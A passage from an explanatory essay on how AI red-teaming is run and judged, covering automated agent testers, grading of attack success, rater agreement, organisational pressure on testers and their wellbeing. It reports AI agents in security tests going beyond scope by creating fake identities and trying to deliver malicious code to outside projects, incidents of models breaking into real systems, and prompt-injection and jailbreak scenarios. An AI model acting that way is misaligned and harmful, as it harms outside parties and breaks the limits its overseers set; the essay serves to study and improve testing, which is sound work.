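Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke, and this time they recorded why they chose their starting point. Each scenario opens with a summary of failed attempts to solve a security challenge, because such summaries had played a part in the incident and are common in long tasks. Starting after failed attempts is a useful working rule. An agent that has run out of legitimate options is more likely to try illegitimate ones, and a tester who always starts from a fresh task will rarely see it in that state.

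The researchers tracked how far each agent went, from looking into an outside target, to creating a fake identity, to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models frequently looked into outside targets. Mythos 5 got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and two models never did. A tester who stopped every run when the agent first looked at an outside project would have found the models much more alike.

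Ending a run too early can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. It wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they were due to end. The researchers think it might have attacked more often if the runs had continued.

Two runs can also end without an attack for different reasons. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as a blocked email connection or a captcha that kept it from opening an account. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking an outsider was out of scope or harmful. Both kinds of run would count as safe in a table of outcomes, but a tester who had read the reasoning would try Mythos 5 again without the captcha.

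Sometimes the explanation is much earlier in the log. In one step, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for projects that fitted the theme of the exercise. When later asked whether the maintainer of the project it found was real, it sometimes argued that the project fitted the theme so well that somebody must have planted it, even though its own search explained the fit.

Chain-of-thought evidence comes from the model under investigation, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify it. It is more useful for choosing the next probe than for establishing why an agent did something.

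### How much does an automated tester reach?

None of these accounts measures how much of an agent's possible behaviour the testers covered. For comparison, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, built an automated tester and counted the tools that agents used during its attacks. They simulated 30 services, including email, payments and smart-home controls, with 914 tools in total, and ran 250 scenarios against each of four agents. Each agent used between 37.1% and 47.6% of the tools at least once.

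That is high by current standards. Two earlier automated methods averaged 13.9% and 23.7% in the same simulation. But even with about 23 tool calls per run, or some 5,800 per agent, more than half of the tools went unused.

The measure is also generous, because it counts a tool after a single use, whatever the agent did with it and whenever in the run. The travel-agent tester covers the payment tool the first time the agent buys a ticket, even if she never interferes with a payment. Covering 47.6% of the tools therefore means covering a much smaller share of the possible interventions.

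Part of the improvement came from mapping which tools produce what other tools need, rather than just letting a language model suggest combinations. Jung and colleagues argue that models favour familiar combinations. Their system starts from a tool that could do harm and works backwards through the map. Its ten most popular tools made up 24.3% of tool use, compared with 43.2% and 48.9% for the earlier methods. This supports the argument only in part, because the comparison does not separate the effect of the map from that of longer runs.

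Human testers probably have favourite tools too, as the travel-agent tester did with email. Nobody seems to have given people the same 914 tools and counted how often they used each one. The experiment would be easy because the software already records every call, and it would show whether people probe places that the automated tester misses.

### What people still decide

The testers in *Organization Matters* did not expect automated tools to take over their work soon. The 11 who hoped for such tools but didn't rely on them said the existing ones were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. One, who checked comments on a social media platform, said judging harmful content often takes human thinking and an emotional understanding that machines lack.

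That objection applies to some agent failures more than others. Software can easily check whether an agent sent €38 to a hotel, but it is much worse at judging whether a customer would regret a non-refundable ticket, which depends on what she said about her dates and how much she minds losing the money. The complaints also concern older tools, used mostly on text and images. Automated testers now find failures in agents that a person with two days would be unlikely to find, so "low performance" is no longer a good general reason to avoid them.

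Another participant had already divided the work between himself and ChatGPT. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model, but most of what he could collect from the web was poor. He began giving ChatGPT single items to rewrite in many versions, and his whole team adopted the method. He still chose the kind of falsehood and the examples to copy.

A university researcher in the study expected this arrangement to last. He argued that experts in each field must supply the first examples and principles, because an automated tool has nothing to work from in a field without data. For the travel agent, that expert might be someone who has worked at an airline's complaints desk and knows that a misspelt name on a ticket can cost more than a bad fare. An automated attacker whose instructions mention only payments and personal data is unlikely to try misspelling a name.

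Feffer and colleagues showed in an experiment that the wording of a brief changes what an automated attacker achieves, and they conclude that automation "does not remove humans from the loop". The automated studies of agents support this. Jung and colleagues listed ten harms and twelve causes, required every user request to be innocent, and limited how many steps a planned attack could have. Their system chose tools and wrote scenarios within those limits. Because every request had to be innocent, the system would not report an agent that helped a malicious user.

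AISI's 100 scenarios are similar. Software generated them and an AI model ran them, but people had decided that each would begin after failed attempts and that the forbidden act would be an attack on an outside software project. Those decisions affected what the test could find more than any later decision did.

None of this proves that people must make these decisions. A language model could propose harms, and in Feffer and colleagues' experiment one rewrote the briefs. But if a company asked a model to write its own instructions, a person would still have to decide what the model should try to protect and whether its list was good enough. People would make fewer, broader choices, each affecting thousands of runs. If the instructions left out the inbox, for example, the omission would recur every night until somebody noticed, rather than wasting two days of one tester's work.

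#### Choosing which logs to read

People also choose what to read afterwards, and automation makes this harder by producing more material. In Jung and colleagues' study, two AI judges agreed that 192 of 1,000 scenarios were harmful, and the researchers inspected all 192 by hand. Reading those runs can expose false alarms but not failures that the judges missed.

A reviewer would probably learn more from a sample of the runs on which the two judges disagreed than from rereading the clear cases. For each agent, roughly 38 to 76 runs were flagged as harmful by only one judge. Counting those runs as harmful, instead of requiring both judges to agree, would have raised the rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the agent.

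Sometimes the mistake comes earlier, in deciding which logs to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search in July 2026 for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents.

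The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

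The second search was very large, but it still depended on someone's idea of what a bad run looks like. Searching for web addresses is a sensible way to find a model that has reached the internet, but it is little help in finding one that deleted its owner's files. If the travel company searched a thousand overnight logs for payments that took the total above €900, it would miss the run where the agent typed a passport number into a stranger's form.

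## Deciding what counts as a finding

A red-teamer who has picked out a suspicious run still has to decide whether to report it. That usually means asking whether the system broke a rule, whether the result would harm anyone, whether it will happen again, and whether it is new enough to report. The answers often conflict. For example, the travel agent's €38 "arrival guarantee" broke no spending limit but wasted the customer's money, it appeared in only some runs, and the company may already have known about the trick.

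### Broken rules and real harm

A chatbot can break a rule without putting anyone in danger. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates *instruction compliance*, whether the model did what the request asked, from *harmful consequence*, whether its output could cause harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news roughly complied by writing a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, but the headline was obviously a joke and the model added that it was false, so nobody would be fooled.

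Useless answers to dangerous questions are harder to classify. One of the dataset builders whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a question about building a bomb with invented instructions. Such an answer counts as a finding if the tester is checking the model's training to refuse, since that training failed and a more capable successor with the same weakness might give instructions that work, but it is poor evidence if she is estimating the danger to the public.

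Wan and colleagues use a different test depending on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply counts as a finding if it offers steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. This is a sensible compromise, but the person applying it has to know enough to recognise harm. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants likewise said that only professionals could judge whether a recipe for poison gas was accurate. None of that study's 22 participants reported red-teaming with specialists from outside computer science.

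Participants described replies that began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material anyway. For example, a reply might open with a refusal to help with phishing and then include a complete phishing email as an illustration. Testers should probably count this as a failure, since the user can copy the email and ignore the refusal, but they will miss it if they read only the first line.

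In other cases, testers are unsure what the rule is. Two participants could not say whether a model that supplies Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request has violated copyright. Another, working abroad, struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home. No single label will be right in both countries, but testers can state which country's law they are applying.

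One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels, which also changed what any success rate on the remaining prompts would mean. For example, a model that failed on 90 of those 100 prompts and on 30 of 300 others would have a failure rate of 30% with the copyright prompts and 10% without them.

### Repetition and novelty

Participants also saw techniques that worked on one model but not another, or that produced an unexpected reply only once. One occurrence can still be a finding, because red-teamers are often looking for an example or an unforeseen problem rather than trying to measure anything. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. So the passport form belonged in the travel company's report, marked as seen once in three runs.

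A single example rarely persuades an organisation to act. "You cannot make a policy on one example. People push back," a practitioner told Singh and colleagues. He said that after somebody reports something odd, others look for more cases and check whether they resemble a recognised harm. If they don't, someone has to define a new label, which he described as a very long process. New kinds of failure may therefore be the hardest findings to get accepted, even though they may also be the most useful.

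The interview studies contain little about how testers decide that a result is new. If a tester gets 12 fake invoices past the travel agent that differ only in the airline's name, she could report 12 findings or one. A reasonable rule is to count them as one finding if a single fix would stop them all, but she may not know whether one would until the engineers have tried.

### Who may define a failure

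Singh and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about who should decide what counts as a finding. An industry practitioner working on AI safety defined a failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", and thought that nobody could define safety for other people. Another practitioner objected that giving crowdworkers a company's definition of harm replaces their values with someone else's. An expert on AI governance, by contrast, thought that organisers undervalued training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust results from people without it.

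They are partly talking about different kinds of failure. Singh and colleagues borrow a distinction between *consentive* risks, such as leaking private information, where people agree on the definition and the danger, and *dissentive* risks, such as unfairness, where they don't. A group of ordinary users shouldn't outvote a doctor on the safe dose of a drug, but the doctor has no special authority on whether a joke about immigrants is demeaning.

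Local knowledge can also matter more than technical training or numbers. A community-college student at the DEF CON exercise asked a model about her small home town in India, got a general reply, and treated it as a failure. A security professional might have passed over it, and someone who had never heard of the town would have struggled to tell that the reply was empty.

Even if a company invites all these people to judge, it still has to choose one policy for its model. It could at least record who judged each result and how they voted, so that engineers can tell a unanimous verdict from a three-to-two split.

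### How often raters agree

Raters disagree even when they work from the same instructions. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its chatbot. The crowdworker who made each attack and three reviewers rated its success on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

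Such measures correct for chance because raw agreement can mislead. If two people each label 10% of replies harmful at random, they will agree on 82% of them, nearly always because both said "harmless".

Newer figures are mostly higher. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of replies to prompts with and without images, and their agreement was 0.799 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. *ASPI* (2026), a study of planted instructions that mislead agents, reports a kappa of 0.775 among three people judging whether attacks had succeeded, but only 0.505 when they judged how useful the agent's work was. The travel company's reviewers would probably also mostly agree on whether the agent had paid a stranger, and agree less often on whether it had booked a good trip.

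These figures don't show that raters have improved since 2022, because the tasks, scales and measures differ. They also depend heavily on the mix of cases. In the 2025 study, agreement ranged from 0.534 for one model's replies to 0.818 for another's. The most common disagreement was over whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, which hardly matters for safety.

On difficult replies, human and automated graders can agree no more often than chance would predict. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes 341 replies on which an automated grader gave inconsistent verdicts when it judged each one five times. A human annotator who had not seen the grader's verdicts matched them 56% of the time (kappa = 0.01).

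### Handing the judgment to software

A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had helped run a contest that produced more than two million chats. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Organisers therefore leave most of the judging to software, and each judging method produces different kinds of errors.

*Keyword matching* is the crudest method. Some versions search for harmful words, and a participant who used one said it could produce many false alarms and misses. Others search for phrases typical of refusals and count every other reply as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues tested a widely used list of 37 such phrases, which includes "never" and "is not". With that list, a complete guide to burglary would count as a refusal if it included the advice "never leave fingerprints". The joke about the pizza-powered Tesla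 counts as a successful attack because it contains none of the phrases.

In *rubric scoring*, software rates each reply on a scale, ideally against written criteria, and the researcher chooses the cutoff at which a reply counts as harmful. In Wan and colleagues' study, one set of 1-to-5 ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only the top score counted. A participant who used StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, said that the same prompt could get different scores on different tries, and argued that nobody can trust an inconsistent evaluator even if it is accurate. This seems too strict, since researchers can average several scores for each reply, although averaging won't correct a mistake that the software makes every time.

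*Judge models* and trained classifiers can take account of meaning, but each relies on a definition of harm from its training or instructions. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same replies from two older open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks.

| Method | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 |
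|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Judge model with stated criteria, answering yes or no | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool did worst. It has no category for misinformation, so it missed a lot of fake news. It also scored each reply without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels show hardly any difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but a researcher who used only the moderation tool would conclude that Llama-3 was easier to attack. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look harder to attack, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from that model, although that difference could be due to chance.

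All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies (89%), but these were mostly replies that were plainly harmless. The evaluators disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks, the replies that a red team most needs to judge correctly.

The human labels are one person's judgments, and the judge model, GPT-4o, is now old. Newer models may do better. In *ASPI*, two more recent judge models agreed with each other at 0.942 and with people at 0.905, both higher than the 0.775 among the people. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the annotator counted 494 of 618 replies as breaches, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Those replies came mostly from the cases that were hardest for the grader, so the gap across all replies may be much smaller.

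Readers often can't tell which definition of harm a published rate is based on. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the evaluating model. Wan and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator against a small sample labelled by people, and one participant in the interview study gave similar advice. Eight of the study's 22 participants used some human checking. One of them ran a machine check, applied rules, and then looked at the results himself.

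### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which they call *measurement validity*. They give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

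Researchers have made a similar mistake with attacks on AI. One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. But the rival's rate was based on one reply per harmful request, while the new method's was based on whichever of 392 replies looked most harmful. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success.

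Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no special attack, on a setting that makes replies more varied. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success of these attacks may come from repetition.

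A judge's errors can also create a difference between systems that are equally safe. If *α* is the true share of attacks that succeed, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge catches × *α*) + (share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags × (1 − *α*))

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failed attacks on the first, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Researchers comparing systems therefore have to check the judge's errors on each one separately.

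Prompts labeled "harmful" may not ask for anything harmful. One set of 160 such prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers the other nine may be responding appropriately, but those answers raise the measured attack success rate.

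### Three rules for the same 100 runs

The travel company faces the same problem with its own agent. Suppose it plants a fraudster's invoice in the inbox and runs the agent 100 times. In 12 runs, the agent pays the fraudster. In nine, it prepares the payment but asks the customer before sending it. In 15, it only reveals the customer's itinerary to the fraudster, and in the remaining 64 it does nothing wrong.

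| What counts as a successful attack | Runs | Success rate | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 12 | 12% | The loss is certain and easy to check |
| The agent pays or prepares a payment | 12 + 9 | 21% | A busy customer may approve whatever the agent prepares |
| The agent pays, prepares a payment or reveals the itinerary | 12 + 9 + 15 | 36% | A stranger learns when the customer will be away from home |

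All three rules are defensible. A product manager could object to the 21% figure, arguing that a careful agent should ask the customer. That objection is good if the confirmation screen shows an unfamiliar recipient, but weak if it shows only "Lisbon hotel, €240".

With 100 runs, the plausible range around the 12% figure is about 7% to 20% from chance alone. More runs would narrow that range, but the three rules would still lead to different answers.

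The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison. Say that after an update the agent pays in four runs, prepares a payment and asks in 22, reveals only the itinerary in five, and does nothing wrong in 69. The update made the agent safer if the company counts only payments (now 4%) or counts everything (31%), but less safe if it counts payments and prepared payments (26%). If the company publishes the separate counts, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

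### Fixing the definition before testing

A company that chooses its rule after seeing these results will be tempted to report 12%, which is one good reason to settle the definition first. Another is consistency: in their November 2026 account of Scale AI's own testing for cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues argue that without written scoring rules, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem.

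Scale AI's graders give each conversation two scores. They first score the user's request, before reading the reply, because the reply affects how malicious the prompt looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. They judge the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't escape notice by asking for a tool in harmless-looking pieces.

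The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the model writes it for someone who wants to check their own code, and a critical one if the user has named a target. The scheme accounts well for the difference between whether a model complies and what harm could result, but the account comes from a company that sells red-teaming and is describing its own methods.

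People can only define failures they have already imagined, which is a reason not to fix everything in advance. For example, a scheme built around help for attackers would be a poor guide for judging an agent that deletes its user's files by mistake. The AI safety practitioner who declined to define safety for others also kept her instructions loose, hoping testers would identify harms the organisers had not considered.

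Teams can have much of both if they separate exploring from measuring. In Wan and colleagues' study, the first author labelled 520 replies as a pilot, wrote a definition based on that experience, and finalised it before labelling the 1,040 replies used in the results. A red team could explore for a day without a fixed definition, write one that evening, and apply it to new runs. Testers could list anything that doesn't fit the definition separately, without counting it in the success rate, and the team could revise the definition before the next round, provided someone has time to read the list.

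### How the rule changes the search

A definition of failure can also influence what testers try next. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that when testers have a list of known harms, they often "lean back on that list", even if the organisers encourage them to look beyond it. They end up reporting problems in the categories they were given.

This is one person's account of what he has seen, and it concerns lists handed out in advance. The further claim, that testers stop probing where an organisation doesn't accept the results, is an inference from his account and from ordinary incentives. None of these studies observed it directly. A tester whose manager has rejected a report of a leaked itinerary could plausibly concentrate on payments next time, but a stubborn tester might collect more leaks until the manager gives in.

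Because the software attack method that got 392 tries used a scoring model to choose which reply to submit, it would discard a harmful reply if the scoring model rated it low, and submit another instead. The final judge never saw the discarded reply.

An experiment could show whether people behave similarly. The travel company could give two groups of testers the same agent for two days and tell only one group, at the end of the first day, that leaked itineraries don't count. It could compare how many probes each group aims at personal data on the second day. If the group that heard the ruling aimed far fewer probes there, the company could not treat a later drop in reported leaks as evidence that the agent had become safer.

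## How jobs, pay and internal politics steer the testing

Managers decide when red-teaming starts, how many people do it, how senior they are and who has to read the worst material. Each of these decisions can affect what testers probe, even if the manager never rules on a finding.

Most of the evidence on office politics comes from *Organization Matters*, whose participants all worked in China. Several of its most striking stories each come from a single participant.

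### Testing an almost finished product

Eleven participants said testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, some failures took far more work to fix than others.

Suppose the travel-booking agent has two weaknesses. It obeys instructions hidden on one kind of hotel page, which engineers can block in an afternoon. It also uses the same process to read strangers' emails and control the customer's card, and separating the two would take two months. With the launch a week away, the manager will probably welcome a report of the first weakness but dread one about the second. After one or two such experiences, a tester may well stop looking for design flaws.

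At the company with the virtual make-up app, the red team's early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release, and one tester said this brought a lot of pressure. Her colleagues had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. She did not describe anyone avoiding a type of failure as a result, so any such effect is an inference.

There are also good reasons to test late. Only a nearly finished agent has its real tools, filters and payment system, and many failures come from how these work together. A tester who attacks an early prototype may spend days on bugs that the engineers were about to remove. *Organization Matters* recommends testing throughout development, which would still include the nearly finished agent, if the company can afford it. A company that can pay for only two days could still spend the first morning on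 the design, before anyone writes code, and ask whether one agent should both read strangers' emails and hold the customer's card.

### When managers want the blue team to win

A tester at an outsourcing firm said that at the start of a project, his boss hinted that the red team shouldn't be too harsh on the blue team. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

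A tester can act on such a hint and still write an accurate report. He can choose familiar attacks that the defenders have probably blocked, drop a promising lead, or start writing up his results early, any of which will make the system look stronger than it is.

Another participant helped test weather-prediction software. His team made the system produce fake disaster reports with entertaining details, and managers at first thought these might help promote the product on social media. The team also got into the underlying systems and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The defenders could not fix the problem, which lay in the system's architecture.

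The participant said that the team began to receive subtle messages from various leaders that its approach was unsustainable, which sounds more like an effort to protect the product than to protect forecasts. The managers may still have had a good reason to stop the attacks, because if the sensors were feeding real forecasts, pausing them could have hidden a real storm. But a company worried about that can move the attack to a copy of the system.

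Junior testers are in a poor position to resist pressure. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. The difference in seniority matters more here than the difference in numbers, since defenders have to secure every part of a system and attackers need only one way in. Another red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns. An intern who hopes for a permanent job has a reason to report problems that the engineers will accept, and little standing to tell a senior colleague that the design is wrong.

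A small team can sometimes gain influence. The red team that adopted ChatGPT to rewrite misinformation took over leading the exercises from the blue team.

In these stories, the red team finds a serious weakness, and people in the organisation oppose or delay the changes needed to fix it. *Organization Matters* calls this pattern *organisational resistance*.

### Safe enough to avoid attention

An engineer at an e-commerce company said, with some irony, that it would not be the least compliant company on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least." She said violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and being the safest would mean giving customers a worse experience.

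A red team at such a company only has to find the failures that might attract a regulator. It will probably check for banned terms and spend little time on problems such as a shopping assistant that talks people into loans they can't repay. The study calls this *organisational mediocracy*, meaning that a company deals with the worst problems and goes no further. The policy is also riskier than it sounds, because if the least compliant company improves, the second least compliant becomes the least compliant.

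The same engineer thought that companies trying to catch up saw security as little more than avoiding mistakes and keeping their users, while Microsoft and Baidu were in a position to take it seriously. This is one employee's view of other companies, but it suggests that how much a company tests may depend on its market position as well as on how dangerous its product is.

The study's third pattern is *organisational inertia*, in which the red team finds little because habit and familiarity have narrowed its search, as with insiders who look only for bugs in a model's training. Resistance and inertia can both leave a company with few fixes, but under resistance somebody at least knows about the problems, as with the weather sensors. Under inertia the problems go unfound, so the short list of findings looks like a good result.

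A narrow scope doesn't prove that any of this is going on. If a company has two days for testing and an agent that can spend customers' money, it makes sense to start with unauthorised payments. A manager who is setting priorities honestly should be able to say what she has postponed and when somebody will test it. Her reaction to a serious problem outside the scope is also evidence of whether she is setting priorities honestly.

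Some of these pressures may be stronger in China, where government agencies helped to compile one tester's keyword list, but launch deadlines exist everywhere. *Organization Matters* cites research by Ali and colleagues, who found that people promoting AI ethics inside companies struggled to get their work prioritised before a product launch and lost key relationships when teams were reorganised. Red-teamers plausibly face similar problems, although they were not part of this research.

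Public accounts of red-teaming at large American developers come mostly from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publish stories about managers who wanted the defenders to win. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information, point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or to raise concerns publicly without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. The lack of similar stories from these companies is therefore weak evidence that their managers behave differently.

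### Who tests the sexual content

The e-commerce engineer also described how women on her team came to do all the testing of AI-generated pornography. When she joined, the team had more men than women. A senior male colleague, who had already resigned, told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could harm men's physical health. Managers gradually replaced the men with women, whom they saw as more "stable" and less likely to quit. She also said meetings felt more normal when a woman presented the material.

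The men were moved off the pornography work because it distressed them, and the women were given more of it because they seemed to be coping. This could also affect the rest of the testing, though that is a guess. If every woman on a team spends her week on pornography, only men are checking everything else, and they may not notice that a shopping assistant recommends diet pills to any woman who asks about dresses. The account of how the work was assigned comes from one woman describing one team.

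Managers face a related problem when choosing who tests a model that might insult a particular group. A red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) said, "you don't want a team full of white guys testing the feature," but also worried about how repeatedly seeing offensive material about themselves would affect testers in the long term.

### Measured harm to testers

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the immediate effect of red-teaming on people targeted by a stereotype. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after spending 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express the stereotype. They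 made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

Distress and negative feelings both rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem and positive feelings did not change measurably. In interviews, they reported a greater sense of agency from helping to protect other people, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

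The study had no comparison group doing a different task, so part of the distress may have come from struggling with an unfamiliar job. Participants who felt more frustrated tended to have larger increases in negative feelings. Frustration is less likely to explain the drop in how they thought others saw their group. Participants completed the second questionnaire straight after the session, so the results don't show how long the effects lasted. The researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible signs of trauma, so a company that screens nobody could see worse reactions. Even with the screening, five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

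Participants based their attacks on the same experiences that made the work painful. A private tutor had heard that parents in one area would hire only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages the tutor to a friend. An outsider might not have thought of that scene. People who test from experience probably probe where they or their friends have been hurt, so a company that recruits them for their insight should expect the work to cause them some distress.

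In 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who worked as content moderators, data labellers or red-teamers and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Some described *moral injury*, the distress caused by acting against one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

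Most respondents were not in crisis. They rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But the people who suffered most may have left their jobs before the survey.

Strain can also affect which probes a tester chooses. One red-teamer liked using a prepared list of prompts because it made it possible to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Using a list is a reasonable way for testers to protect themselves, but it limits the test to what somebody else imagined. Another participant said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgment. A tester who no longer notices that a reply is cruel won't report it. These are remarks by two people, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether distress changes what testers try.

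### Reasoning from other jobs

Researchers know much more about content moderators, who decide whether posts and images stay on a platform. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators at international contractors and a smaller American group. About 26% of the moderators in each group scored above a questionnaire's cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% did for depression. In the American group, clinical interviewers rated moderators' symptoms as much more severe than those of data labellers and technical support staff.

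Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace culture tended to be more depressed, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure to harmful material alone does not determine the risk. They suggest that similar risks are emerging in red-teaming, but they are extrapolating from a different job. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful material, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours.

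Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teamers' work is distinctive because they also help to create the material. To find out whether a chatbot would help an abuser, a tester has to think of what an abuser would write, stay in that role while the model replies, record the result and start again.

The argument relies on comparing red-teamers with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators. Some actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a woman they knew was not real, though less when she communicated only by text. The text version is closest to typing at a chatbot, so the experiment gives some reason for concern about red-teamers, but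 not for assuming that they react as strongly as people who can see a victim.

Pendse and colleagues also quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote about their own red-teaming in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. Selinger and Leong expected to remember one image of a dead face "for way too long" and said the work takes a deep emotional toll. Their testimony is directly about red-teaming, but it comes from two people who chose to write about it.

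Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation as an industry. Social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content, and those employees often underestimated harms to women and minorities. The companies later relied on contingent workers and were slow to address the psychological harm the work caused them. AI companies are testing for much the same categories of harm, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that they could repeat both mistakes. Their essay gives good reasons to study the question but reports no new data on testers.

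#### What employers provide

Some employers already offer support. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI emphasizes mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when describing its work with outside testers. Anthropic measured the well-being of its crowdworkers, who felt positive about the task. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy. By contrast, *Organization Matters* reports that most of its participants' companies offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said staff had to look after their own mental health.

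Recruitment may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found many participants through companies that agreed to pass on an invitation, and such companies may treat their staff better than most.

Only five of the nine red-teamers in that survey used the professional support available to them. That could mean the others were coping, feared for their jobs or found the sessions unhelpful. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called red-teaming events safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists.

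Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing habits from other professions, such as the exercises actors use to step out of a role. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for hostile work and talk to colleagues afterwards about how it felt. Managers could also vary people's projects. These ideas are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues have not tested them on red-teamers.

Employers can also let testers decline topics that upset them. This protects the testers, but if everyone on a team declines child abuse, nobody tests for it. Somebody has to track which topics people have declined and find a specialist willing to test them.

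### Warnings and pay for crowd workers

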